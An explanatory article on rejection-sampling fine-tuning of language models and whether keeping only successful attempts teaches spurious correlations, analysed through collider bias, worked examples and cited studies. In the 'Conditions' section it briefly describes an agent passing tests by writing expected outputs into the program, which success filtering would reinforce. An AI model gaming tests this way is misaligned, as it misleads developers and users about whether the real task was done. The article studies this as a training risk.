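# Does training only on successful attempts teach AI models false connections?

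## Training on successful attempts, and how selection can mislead

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains language models on successful attempts at a task. A developer has a model attempt many tasks, checks the final result of each attempt, discards the failures and trains a model to imitate the rest. Usually a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or a programming task that comes with tests. Developers use the method to teach models to reason step by step and to work as agents, which act over many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web.

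An attempt can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the model's choices, such as an easy task, a lucky guess, or a check that accepts a wrong solution. Statisticians have known since the 1940s that selecting cases by their outcome can make unrelated causes of that outcome look related. A model trained only on successes may learn such false relations and act on them.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the prompt, the model's reasoning and actions, and any replies from tools or the environment. A policy, here usually a language model, assigns a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. The generator is the policy that produced the trajectories, and the learner is the policy trained on them. They may be the same model. The checker is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and success filtering means keeping only the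 trajectories that pass it.

### The basic loop

An early and very plain version comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They wanted a model to write a rationale, a short chain of reasoning, before each answer. Human-written rationales are expensive, so they had the model write its own:

1. Take a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers but no rationales, and a handful of worked examples (ten, for instance) that do have rationales.
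2. Put the worked examples in front of each question. The model continues the pattern and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
3. Compare that answer with the known one. If they match, keep the rationale; if not, discard it. Nobody checks the rationale itself.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept rationales, which means training it further so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of that text.
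5. Have the improved model attempt the questions again, and repeat until performance levels off.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained model rather than the latest one, to reduce the risk of overfitting. The latest model generates the next batch of rationales.

The loop assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular kept rationale is good, and on multiple-choice questions a guess will sometimes be right. They also point out that the loop closely resembles reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts its probabilities according to a reward. If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, so training never directly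 pushes the model away from its failures.

It worked well for its time. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had trained to answer directly. (That figure belongs to the full method, which also shows the model the right answer to questions it failed and asks for an explanation.)

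### Reasoning models and software agents

The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, explains that a statistician who cannot draw samples from a complicated distribution can draw from a simpler one and reject the draws that fail some criterion. With language models, the simpler distribution is whatever the current model writes, and the complicated one is good answers. The chapter mainly covers a related use, where the filter is a reward model, a second model that scores answers for quality. Lambert (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that drawing more candidates helps only if the scorer can tell good answers from bad, a condition that applies to any filter.

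Large developers tend to use the method as one stage among several. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), put it between two stages of reinforcement learning. Tencent did the same in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents. After the first stage, Tencent had the model attempt each question four times and kept about a million examples with correct answers and sound reasoning. It then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, because the outputs of the model trained with reinforcement learning had become too narrow.

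*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) is a small, recent example of training a reasoning model on successful attempts. It uses ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, attempt the 1,076 training inputs, most of them twice. It solved 959. They added 170 correct trajectories from another set of puzzles, then removed those that had reached the length limit, repeated themselves or contained phrases such as "best guess", and kept only the shortest one or two per input. Training on the remaining 1,036 trajectories took about seven hours on a single graphics processor.

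The score on hidden puzzles eventually rose from 26.81 to 44.03, but most of that gain came from changes to how the model ran at test time. The fine-tuned model scored 28.19 in its first run on those puzzles, and Nguyen and Trinh had too few repeat runs to tell whether that 1.4-point increase was more than noise.

For software agents, the checker is normally a set of tests. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) set out to train an agent that can keep working for ten hours or more. They collected 100,000 substantial code changes from public software projects and turned each into a task in which the agent is given the project as it stood just before the change and has to write the change. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test, including the older tests that check existing behaviour as well as those for the new function. Kimi K3, a strong existing model, generated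 the attempts using three different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on the attempts that earned a reward of 1, then went on to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model therefore imitated another model's successes, unlike the Qwen model in the puzzle study, which imitated its own.

Neither project is unusual in training on successful attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for training agents, and *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses it as the standard baseline for reasoning models. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) includes robots fine-tuned on their own successful practice sessions among its examples of the method.

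### Why developers like it

Much of the appeal of fine-tuning on filtered trajectories is its simplicity. It uses the same loss function as ordinary instruction tuning, so a team that can do one can do the other. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the developer doesn't have to estimate how likely success is from each intermediate point, or compute the gradients that reinforcement learning requires. The developer only has to judge whether each finished attempt passed.

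Reinforcement learning is also harder to run on long tasks. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025), a paper on training agents to search the web and assemble an answer, describes it as unstable and inefficient on such tasks because rewards are rare and the number of possible action sequences is enormous. The Tencent team says reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning but is an expensive way to produce reasoning data in bulk.

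The filter does seem to help, though by widely varying amounts. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 with and without success filtering. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 before fine-tuning, 0.205 after fine-tuning without the filter, and 0.421 after fine-tuning with it. Nearly all of the filter's benefit there came from preventing damage, since the filtered model scored barely higher than the original.

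Slinko and colleagues found a much milder effect on a benchmark of real software bugs. Their model fixed 7.0% of the bugs before training, 28.5% after training on an equal mix of passing and failing attempts by a stronger model, and 30.9% after training on only the passing ones. Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, and filtering out the failures added 2.4 percentage points. Filtering can also waste data, since about 61% of the attempts in the public dataset they used had failed, and the usual method discards all of those.

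These experiments measured success rates. A model can score higher on average and still have learned a false connection from its training trajectories, if that connection rarely causes failures on the benchmark. The scores therefore don't show whether selecting successful attempts taught the model false connections.

### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

Imagine a town where 400 restaurants open in the same year, half on the main street and half on side streets. Half the restaurants in each group serve good food, so food quality is unrelated to location. A restaurant survives if it is on the main street, serves good food, or both, and closes otherwise.

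| Location | Opened | Good food among those | Still open a year later | Good food among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Side street | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 100 (100%) |

A visitor who eats only at restaurants that are still open will find that the side-street ones are always good and the main-street ones are good half the time. This is because the bad side-street restaurants have closed, not because a main-street address makes the cooking worse.

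Survival in this example is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from those causes collide at the variable. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes look related when they are not. This is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital records. A patient without diabetes must have had some other reason to be in hospital, so other illnesses appear more often among these patients than in the general population.

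Selection on a collider creates a link between its causes only when they combine in certain ways. If a restaurant needed both good food and a good location to survive, all 100 survivors would have both, and the visitor would have no differences in food or location to compare.

The link in the table is also real among the restaurants that are still open, so someone choosing where to eat can use it and head for a side street. It misleads when applied to a population that hasn't been through the selection, as when an investor opens a new restaurant on a side street believing the address will improve the food. A learner is more often in the investor's position than the diner's, because it trains on attempts that have already passed and then has to make new ones.

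People often confuse colliders with confounders. A confounder influences both an action and its outcome, which distorts the apparent effect of the action. Suppose restaurant owners with large savings buy more advertising and also survive more bad months. Savings is then a confounder, because it makes advertising correlate with survival even if advertising brings in no customers. Analysts usually correct for this by comparing owners with similar savings. But comparing cases with the same value of a collider creates a false link. The false link among surviving restaurants disappears when the analyst also counts the closed ones.

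### The causal graph of a filtered attempt

The same kind of diagram describes a language model's attempt. Four arrows point to a central node called "passed".

One arrow starts from the action the model chose at the step in question, another from the difficulty of the task, and a third from chance, meaning things outside the model's control, such as whether a search engine happens to return the right page that day. The last starts from checker error, the gap between what the check verifies and what the developer wanted. That gap can exist even when the check on the answer is exact. Nguyen and Trinh had an AI agent read all 1,144 trajectories from their first two rounds of collection, all of which ended in the correct grid. The agent removed 16, seven of them because the reasoning contradicted itself. A trajectory that passes even though its reasoning or result is wrong is called a false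 positive.

The developer keeps only the attempts that passed, so a single arrow leads from "passed" to the training data. "Passed" is a collider, and success filtering selects on it.

Real cases often need another arrow in the causal diagram, from difficulty to action, because a generator reads the task before it acts and may well behave differently on a hard one. Difficulty is then a confounder too. Confounding and selection call for different remedies, and comparing the kept trajectories with the unfiltered ones helps to tell them apart. An induced dependence is a statistical link that appears in the kept trajectories but not in the unfiltered ones, so a link that appears in both was not created by the filter.

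An induced dependence need not be harmful. In another invented case, an agent sometimes rereads a file before editing it, at random. Easy tasks pass either way, but hard tasks pass only if it rereads. Among the kept attempts, rereading is therefore more common on hard tasks, and a learner that copies this pattern has learned something useful. In a second invented case, the agent makes careless edits at random, and the tests are lax for projects in one programming language. Careless edits pass the filter in that language but rarely in others, so the learner comes to make them whenever it sees the language. The edits work no better in that language, which makes this a spurious dependence: a learned reliance on a feature that does not affect whether the action works, so that the behaviour fails when the feature changes.

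*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) applies the collider argument to an earlier stage of training, pretraining. It treats the prompt as the collider and argues that biased collection of pretraining text ties the events mentioned in a prompt to particular answers. By contrast, developers who filter for success select the data deliberately and know the exact rule they used.

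There are three answers to whether a model trained on the kept attempts learns a spurious dependence. The first is that imitating success is safe. Russo proves that a learner that perfectly imitated unlimited successful trajectories would succeed at least as often as the model that generated them. The second is that a check on the final result gives equal credit to every step before it, so the learner also copies useless steps and bad habits that happened to occur in successful attempts. The third is that the filter matters less than which model produced the attempts and what that model could see.

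## When filtering links an action to its circumstances: the calculation

Keeping only successful attempts can link an agent's action to the difficulty of the task. A short calculation shows how strong the link is and when there is none.

### The filtering formula

Take one moment in an attempt at which the generator has to choose what to do next. Everything it can see at that moment (the prompt, its own earlier steps, any replies from tools) is the situation, x. The calculation uses these quantities:

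- π₀(a|x) is the probability that the generator takes action a in situation x.
- Q(x,a) is the chance that the attempt eventually passes the checker if the generator takes action a and then carries on in its usual way.
- V(x) is the average chance of passing in situation x, weighting each action by how often the generator takes it.

Suppose the generator reaches situation x a thousand times. It takes action a in 1,000 × π₀(a|x) of those attempts, and 1,000 × π₀(a|x) × Q(x,a) of them pass. Counting every action, 1,000 × V(x) attempts pass. So the share of kept attempts that contain action a is

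π₀(a|x) × Q(x,a) / V(x)

Russo derives the same expression from Bayes' rule. It defines the success-conditioned policy, the policy that perfect imitation of unlimited successful trajectories would give.

Filtering therefore multiplies the frequency of each action by Q(x,a)/V(x). An action becomes twice as common if attempts that include it pass twice as often as average, and stays as common as it was if it makes no difference to passing. An action the generator never takes stays at zero, however good it is.

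The filter also multiplies each situation's share of the data by V(x) divided by the overall pass rate, so situations in which the generator usually fails become rarer.

### Easy and hard tasks

In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent checks its work before submitting half the time, at random, whatever the task. Out of 4,000 attempts:

| Task | Action | Attempts | Chance of passing | Kept |
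|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Checks | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Easy | Skips | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Hard | Checks | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Hard | Skips | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Before filtering, the agent checked on 50% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Among the kept attempts, it checked on 51% of the easy tasks (950 of 1,850) and 75% of the hard ones (600 of 800). The odds of checking are now about 1.06 to 1 on easy tasks and 3 to 1 on hard ones, so filtering has raised the odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated, from 1 to about 2.8. It has also reduced hard tasks from 50% of the data to 30% (800 of 2,650).

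This is an induced dependence, because checking and difficulty are unrelated in the unfiltered attempts. It does no harm here, since a learner that copies the new frequencies passes 92.6% of easy tasks and 50% of hard tasks, while the generator passes 92.5% and 40%.

The same holds for any set of success chances. If the learner picks each action with probability π₀(a|x) × Q(x,a) / V(x), its chance of passing is the average of Q² divided by the average of Q, which equals

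V(x) + (variance of Q across the generator's actions) / V(x)

A variance can't be negative, so the learner does at least as well as the generator in every situation. It does strictly better whenever the generator's actions differ in their chance of passing. This argument covers a single decision, and Russo's theorem extends it to attempts with many decisions.

The link is also temporary if the developer repeats the loop. Suppose the learner becomes the next generator and imitation is perfect every time. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by the same factors as the first, so after two rounds the agent checks on 53% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones. With enough rounds, it would nearly always check on both. The pattern after one round is therefore an early stage of learning to check everywhere, though it looks like a rule to check when the task is hard. The agent is further along on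 hard tasks because checking matters more for success there.

### When filtering creates no link

The odds ratio of 2.8 comes entirely from the success chances. Checking multiplies the chance of passing by 3 on hard tasks (0.60/0.20) and by about 1.06 on easy ones (0.95/0.90), and 3 divided by 1.06 is about 2.8. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule, versions of which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. The odds ratio among selected cases equals the original odds ratio times a factor that measures how far the two causes' joint effect on selection departs from the product of their separate effects.

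If checking had multiplied the chance of passing by the same number on both kinds of task, filtering would have created no link. To prove it, suppose the chance of passing is a product of one factor for the situation and one for the action, Q(x,a) = f(x) × g(a), and suppose the generator chooses its action without regard to the situation. Then V(x) is f(x) times the average of g. In the filtering formula f(x) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

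π₀(a) × g(a) / (average of g)

The situation has dropped out, so the kept attempts contain each action equally often in every situation.

The converse also holds. Suppose each action a makes up the same share, h(a), of the kept attempts in every situation. Rearranging the formula gives Q(x,a) = V(x) × h(a)/π₀(a), which is again a factor for the situation times a factor for the action. So if the generator acts at random and takes every action at least occasionally, filtering creates a link exactly when the product condition fails.

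If a generator already behaves differently on hard tasks, filtering under the product condition preserves the odds ratio but not the percentages. For example, if an agent checks on 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and checking doubles the chance of passing on both, then after filtering, 33% of the easy attempts and 75% of the hard ones include checking. The odds ratio is 6 before and after.

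*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) describes a medical example that meets the same condition. Surgery protects patients by removing a tumour, a gene variant changes their risk of a heart attack, and the two ways of dying are independent. A patient survives only by escaping both. Having had the surgery is unrelated to having the variant among survivors, but the two are related among those who died. The paper points out that two independent causes of the same outcome are always related in at least one of the two outcome groups, here the survivors and the dead.

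Long agent tasks can have this structure. For example, an agent might have to find the right file and then make the right edit. It takes care at each step half the time, regardless of whether it takes care at the other, and care raises its chance of getting a step right from 50% to 90%. Among the attempts that pass, 64% have careful editing, whether the search was careful or careless. Among the failures, careful editing appears in 26% of the attempts with a careful search and 42% of those with a careless one. A developer who studied only the failures would therefore find a link between careful searching and careless editing that is absent from the successes.

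The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps. If a hundred steps must each independently go right, the chance of passing is the product of a hundred probabilities, one for each step. Filtering then makes good choices more common at every step without correlating the choices at different steps.

Filtering creates a correlation when one cause of success can make up for another, as good food made up for a side-street address in the restaurant example. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reading the documentation and, independently, a 50% chance of searching a forum. Each source it uses has an independent 50% chance of supplying the fix, and the attempt passes if either does. Among the kept attempts, the agent searched the forum in 60% of those where it had read the documentation and in all of those where it hadn't. A learner that picks up this pattern learns to search the forum when it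 has skipped the documentation, which is sensible.

Real tasks usually mix the two structures. A software agent has to get many things right, but it can often run the tests, find a mistake and fix it, so a later step can make up for an earlier one. Filtering should link steps most strongly where such recovery is possible. Standard causal diagrams have no notation for how causes combine, as Hernán and colleagues note, so the four arrows that meet at "passed" are compatible with a strong link, a weak one or none.

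### Why random sampling acts like an experiment

Medical researchers use randomised trials to rule out confounders. Chance decides who gets a drug, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else.

A language model that samples its output does something similar at every step. It computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. Among attempts with the same visible history, only the draw decides whether the agent checks its work, and the draw is unrelated to the task's true difficulty, even difficulty that nobody recorded, as long as it wasn't in the generator's input either. The difference between Q(x, check) and Q(x, skip) is therefore the real effect of checking at that point on the chance of passing, given that the same generator continues afterwards. If the checker accepts wrong work, the difference measures the effect on passing, not on being right.

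*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) appears to contradict this, stating that selection bias "cannot be removed by randomized experiments". Hernán and colleagues explain why with a drug trial from which some patients drop out because of side effects or worsening illness. Randomisation made the groups comparable at the start, but the patients who remain at the end were selected afterwards. Success filtering also selects after randomisation, and it is an extreme case because it removes every failure from the data.

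Keeping only the successful attempts loses information. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that when two variables both influence selection, no method can recover how one originally depended on the other from the selected cases alone, however many there are, without further assumptions. Their proof constructs two different worlds that produce identical selected data. The same can be done with the easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent checks on 51% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, and passes 92.5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones whether or not it checks. It would leave the same kept attempts as the agent in the table.

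A developer is better placed than the researchers running the drug trial, because the developer usually also has the failures, or at least the generator's probabilities. Dividing each action's share of the kept attempts by the generator's probability gives Q/V. On hard tasks, Q/V is 1.5 for checking and 0.5 for skipping, which recovers the true 3 to 1 ratio of their success rates. The filtered data still reflects the action's effect, because that effect is what changed the frequencies.

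The successful attempts misrepresent how the agent originally behaved on hard tasks. But a learner that only needs to act well can copy the frequencies of actions in them, because filtering has shifted those frequencies towards the actions that really raise the chance of passing.

The standard corrections for selection bias need care for the same reason. Inverse probability weighting, which Hernán and colleagues recommend for many studies, gives more weight to the remaining cases that were more likely to drop out. If three of four similar patients drop out, the fourth counts four times. Weighting each kept attempt by 1/Q(x,a) would restore the generator's original behaviour and so cancel the benefit of filtering.

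Weighting by 1/V(x) restores only the mix of tasks. In the example, each kept hard attempt would count 2.5 times and each easy one about 1.1 times. Hard tasks would again make up half the data, but the checking rates would stay at 51% and 75%. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a similar correction for a simulated drug trial that recruits 70% of severely ill patients but 30% of mildly ill ones. It estimates the effect separately at each severity level, then combines the results in proportion to each level's share of the whole population.

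### What breaks the argument

The comparison with an experiment fails if the generator acts on information that the learner lacks. In a modified version of the example, the generator can see how hard each task is and checks on 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. The learner can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, so it has to check at a single rate. It would check half the time and pass 66.3% of tasks if it imitated every attempt, but would check 43% of the time and pass 64.8% if it imitated only the successes.

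Filtering has made checking rarer even though checking helps on both kinds of task. The generator did most of its checking on hard tasks, which fail more often, so the filter removed many of the attempts that included checking. Difficulty is a hidden confounder because it changed the generator's probability of checking but is missing from the learner's input, so the random draw no longer protects against it. Developers can create the same problem by giving the generator hints and deleting them before training.

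Pooling attempts from several generators has a similar effect. Suppose a strong model always opens with a numbered plan and passes 80% of tasks, a weak model never writes one and passes 40%, and the plan itself contributes nothing. With equal numbers of attempts from each, two thirds of the kept ones contain a plan, up from half, because the stronger model writes the plans. Russo notes that the theory still covers pooled attempts if the situation includes the full history. After writing a plan, a perfect imitator would continue as the strong model does, so it would gain from the mixture. A less capable learner may learn to write the plan without acquiring the strong model's skill.

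Finite data also produce links by chance. If a rare situation has only five kept attempts, and the generator shows a habit half the time that doesn't affect success, the chance that all five attempts contain the habit is 1 in 32. With a thousand such habits, independent of one another, about 31 would appear in all five, and the successes alone would give no way to tell them from actions that helped. Hernán and colleagues distinguish chance associations, which shrink as a sample grows, from structural ones, which don't. Unfiltered data contain chance links too, but filtering leaves fewer attempts at hard tasks, which makes such links more likely there.

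The learner may also be unable to represent the target. In the original table, where the generator checks at random, a learner that can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones has to use one checking rate for both. The kept data put that rate at 58%, closer to the 51% for easy tasks than to the 75% for hard ones, because 70% of the kept attempts are easy. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 63%. The shortage of hard tasks makes no difference to a perfect learner, which treats each situation separately, but it moves a limited learner's rate towards whatever works on easy tasks. If an action helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones, the compromise can lower success on the hard ones. Nearly all of Russo's results concern exact imitation, and they don't address finite data or the approximations a trained network makes.

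### From an induced to a spurious dependence

A dependence created by filtering becomes spurious when the learner attaches it to the wrong feature. Suppose an agent can fix a bug by rewriting a whole file or by patching a few lines, and does each half the time. Patching passes 60% of the time in both small and large projects, while rewriting passes 90% of the time in small projects and 20% in large ones. After filtering, rewrites make up 60% of the remaining attempts on small projects and 25% of those on large ones. Both changes from the original 50% favor the method that passes more often for that project size.

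Suppose that every small project in the training set is in Python and every large one is in Java. The kept attempts then fit "rewrite more often in Python" just as well as "rewrite more often in small projects". A learner that adopts the Python rule and is then given large Python projects will rewrite 60% of the time and pass 36% of the tasks, where the generator would have passed 40%. The unfiltered attempts couldn't have taught this rule, because the generator rewrote half the time in both languages. The failure required both filtering, which linked rewriting to small projects, and a training set in which project size always matched language.

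The proof that success never falls still holds for the situations in the generator's training, but those didn't include a large Python project. Comparing the kept attempts with the unfiltered ones would show that the link came from the filter, but it wouldn't reveal the failure. Changing only the suspect feature of a task, for example by translating a large Java project into Python, shows whether the learner wrongly relies on that feature.

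### Evidence from language models

The closest study of selection-induced links in language models, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), concerns the text they learn from before any success filtering. McMilin notes that a person's sex at birth doesn't depend on the year, but both affect whether the person has a Wikipedia biography, because for much of history women had less access to the resources that lead to fame. Among people with biographies, year of birth is therefore correlated with gender.

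McMilin tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, had picked this up. The models had to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", which give no clue to gender. The probability they gave to female pronouns rose with the date, with a correlation above 0.75, comparable to that in models McMilin had trained specifically to predict gendered words in Wikipedia biographies. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), McMilin's follow-up with 60 sentences for each date, found no obvious trend from the smaller to the larger versions of the two models.

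The results are consistent with the collider explanation but don't rule out others. McMilin drew the causal diagram from intuition and background knowledge, and had no model trained on an unselected sample of people for comparison. The closest thing to a control was a test using the names of Reddit forums, where the relevant selection had probably affected RoBERTa's training data but not BERT's. BERT's correlation was between a fifth and a tenth of RoBERTa's. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and McMilin calls for more robust testing.

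A long task in which every step must independently go right meets the product condition. Exceptions like this make McMilin's statement that independent causes of selection become associated "for all but trivial special cases" too strong for success filtering.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studied agents that store past attempts and consult them later. It used test questions built around misleading patterns in such memories, including patterns that arise from conditioning on a collider. On a set of simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3.6-27B solved 51.9% without a memory and between 63.7% and 86.2% with one of four memory systems. On the collider questions, its rate of spurious reasoning rose from 15.8% without a memory to between 33.2% and 45.8% with one. A current model can therefore act on such a pattern when its memory contains one. However, the agents retrieved the stored text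 and did not train on it, and the entries were selected by whether they were stored, which need not depend on success.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines selection on correct answers, the same rule that success filtering uses, in tests of whether a model uses its written reasoning. In these tests, evaluators change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Keeping only the questions that the model first answered correctly selects on a collider, because the model can be right either by following its reasoning or by taking a shortcut that bypasses it, and either can make up for the other. The paper treats difficulty separately, as a confounder that affects both the first answer and the response to the change. The collider path requires the model to use shortcuts at least some of the time. The paper detected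 no shortcuts in its runs with neutral framing, so those runs could not test this path.

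## The case that imitating success is a safe improvement

Russo gives the fullest defence of success filtering as a cautious way to improve a policy. A learner that imitates successes properly can't do worse than the policy that generated them, and when the method fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. On this view, the dependence that filtering induces is not a concern, because it only reflects which actions work better in which situations. The argument starts from a theorem about perfect imitation.

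### The best step of its size

Suppose a developer wants to improve a generator without changing its behavior much. The theorem requires a measure of the improvement and a measure of the change.

Russo's "first-order improvement" adds up the gains in the chance of passing across the situations the generator reaches. Each gain comes from letting the new policy choose the next action, then handing control back to the generator. The sum is an approximation, because in real use the new policy would keep control and reach different situations.

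The chi-squared distance measures how much the probabilities of actions in a situation have changed. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the actions, weighted by how often the generator takes each one, so it is zero if nothing has changed. Russo adds up this distance over the situations that occur in successful trajectories.

The theorem is that no policy within the same distance of the generator has a larger first-order improvement than the success-conditioned policy. An action's relative advantage, Q/V − 1, is the fraction by which its chance of passing exceeds the average for that situation. By the filtering formula, filtering changes each action's probability by exactly that fraction. The first-order improvement of any policy is a weighted sum of each action's fractional change in probability times its relative advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,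 for changes of a given overall size, this sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the relative advantages, and filtering makes them equal.

This makes success filtering similar to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method that also limits how far each update moves the model. The developer chooses the limit in PPO, whereas in success filtering the limit is however far the filtering happens to move the model. Calling the result "best within that distance" is therefore a modest claim, since a developer who knew every action's chance of passing could move the model much further, so that it always picked the best action.

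### Action-influence

How far filtering moves the policy depends on how much the generator's choices matter. Russo measures this with action-influence, defined for each situation as

(standard deviation of Q across the generator's actions / V)²

Action-influence is zero if every action the generator takes is equally likely to lead to a pass, or if the generator always takes the same action. Russo proves that, in every situation, action-influence equals both the relative first-order improvement and the chi-squared distance the policy moves.

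The hard tasks from the earlier example illustrate the equality. The agent checks its work half the time. It passes 60% of the time when it checks and 20% when it doesn't, so it passes 40% overall.

- **Action-influence:** each action's chance of passing is 20 points from the average, which is half of the average, and half squared is 0.25.
- **Distance:** filtering raises checking from 50% to 75% and lowers skipping from 50% to 25%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, each 0.5 away from 1, so the average square is again 0.25.
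- **Improvement:** the chance of passing rises from 40% to 50%, an increase of a quarter.

The effect is much smaller in Russo's own example. A policy chooses at random between two levers, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After filtering, 49.5% of the remaining attempts use the first lever and 50.5% use the second. A learner that copies these frequencies succeeds with probability 0.50005, up from 0.5. The action-influence is 0.0001, which correctly predicts this relative improvement of one part in ten thousand. Always pulling the second lever would succeed with probability 0.505, so imitation does no harm here but captures only 1% of the improvement that could have been learned from the data.

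Repeating the loop helps slowly. After k perfect rounds, the odds of pulling the better lever are (0.505/0.495) to the power k, so it takes 110 rounds to reach 90% and 230 to reach 99%. Russo left open whether repeated rounds always reach the best policy. Brun and Sun prove that they do for a broad class of decision problems, if each round is exact and the first generator has some chance of success from every situation. "Best" here means best among policies that use only actions the first generator sometimes takes. For problems with a single decision, they show that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The multiplier in that bound becomes very large as the second-best action's success rate approaches the best action's. However small that gap is, log(1/D)/ε rounds are enough, where D is how often the first generator takes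 a best action.

Most attempts involve many decisions, but in the first-order measure the learner makes only one of them. Russo extends the result one decision at a time. If the learner makes the next choice and the generator makes all later ones, the chance of passing can't fall. It also can't fall when the learner takes over the choice after that, and so on until the learner makes all the remaining choices. The true relative improvement in every situation is therefore at least as large as the action-influence.

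The chi-squared distance also shows which changes are easy. Dropping a common action adds little to the distance, but making a rare action common adds a great deal. For a fixed distance, an action with probability δ can rise only to roughly the square root of δ, so an action the generator takes once in ten thousand attempts could reach about 1%, up to a constant factor. Filtering is therefore better at removing common bad actions than at spreading good actions the generator rarely takes.

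Because movement equals improvement, Russo suggests using movement as a diagnostic. A developer could take successful trajectories held back from training, compare the two models' probabilities at every step, and estimate the first-order improvement without running new attempts. But the equality holds only for the success-conditioned policy itself. A badly trained network also moves away from its starting point, and Russo leaves open how the measure behaves in realistic training.

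### The link to reinforcement learning

REINFORCE is the classic policy gradient method. The developer samples attempts from the current model and, for each one, computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that attempt more likely. The developer then multiplies each change by the attempt's reward and moves the parameters in the direction of the average.

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, failures add nothing to the sum, as in STaR. Imitating the kept attempts averages the same changes over the successes instead of over all attempts. The two averages point in the same direction, and the only difference is that the imitation average is longer by a factor of one over the pass rate. At a pass rate of 25%, the imitation step is four times as long, which the developer can correct by lowering the learning rate.

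The match is exact only for the first step after sampling. REINFORCE then requires new attempts from the updated model, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually takes many steps on the same batch. Russo argues that the old attempts are not out of date in that case, because they define the target the model is trained to fit.

Many reinforcement learning methods also push the model away from its failures. With unlimited samples, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 wouldn't change the direction of a REINFORCE step. This doubles every reward and subtracts 1, and subtracting a constant has no effect on average because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1. So if training only on successes teaches false connections even with unlimited data, a REINFORCE step that penalizes failures teaches them too. Any difference between the two methods must come from limited samples or the number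 of steps taken on each batch.

### Conditions

The guarantee holds only if the learner has all the information that shaped the generator's choices and is given the same kinds of task. The earlier examples with hidden difficulty and large Python projects each violated one of these conditions.

Passing the checker must also mean achieving the real goal, because Russo's theorem is about the chance of passing. If an agent can pass a set of tests by writing the expected outputs into the program, filtering will make that trick more common, and the measured success rate will rise in line with the theorem.

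The last condition, exact fitting, is very demanding for plain text, where a successful trajectory is a text that passed the checker. If the checker always gives the same text the same verdict, a learner that perfectly reproduced the distribution of successful texts would write only passing texts. After one round, it would solve every training problem that the generator had any chance of solving. (The 50% pass rate on hard tasks came from changing one decision and leaving the rest of the attempt to the generator.) The learner would have to identify, at every word, which continuations still lead to a correct answer. A trained model that still fails on such problems has not fitted the target exactly, so the guarantee that it can't do worse than the generator doesn't automatically apply to it.

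### How much an imperfect fit can cost

Russo gives a bound for learners that fall short. Let Δ be the excess loss: how much worse the learner predicts successful trajectories than a perfect imitator would, added up over a whole attempt. The learner's pass rate then differs from the perfect imitator's by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

M measures distribution shift. It is the largest value, across all situations, of how often the perfect imitator would reach a situation divided by how often that situation occurs in the successful trajectories. M matters because the training loss weights mistakes by how often each situation occurs in the successful trajectories, but the learner will have to act in whatever situations it meets.

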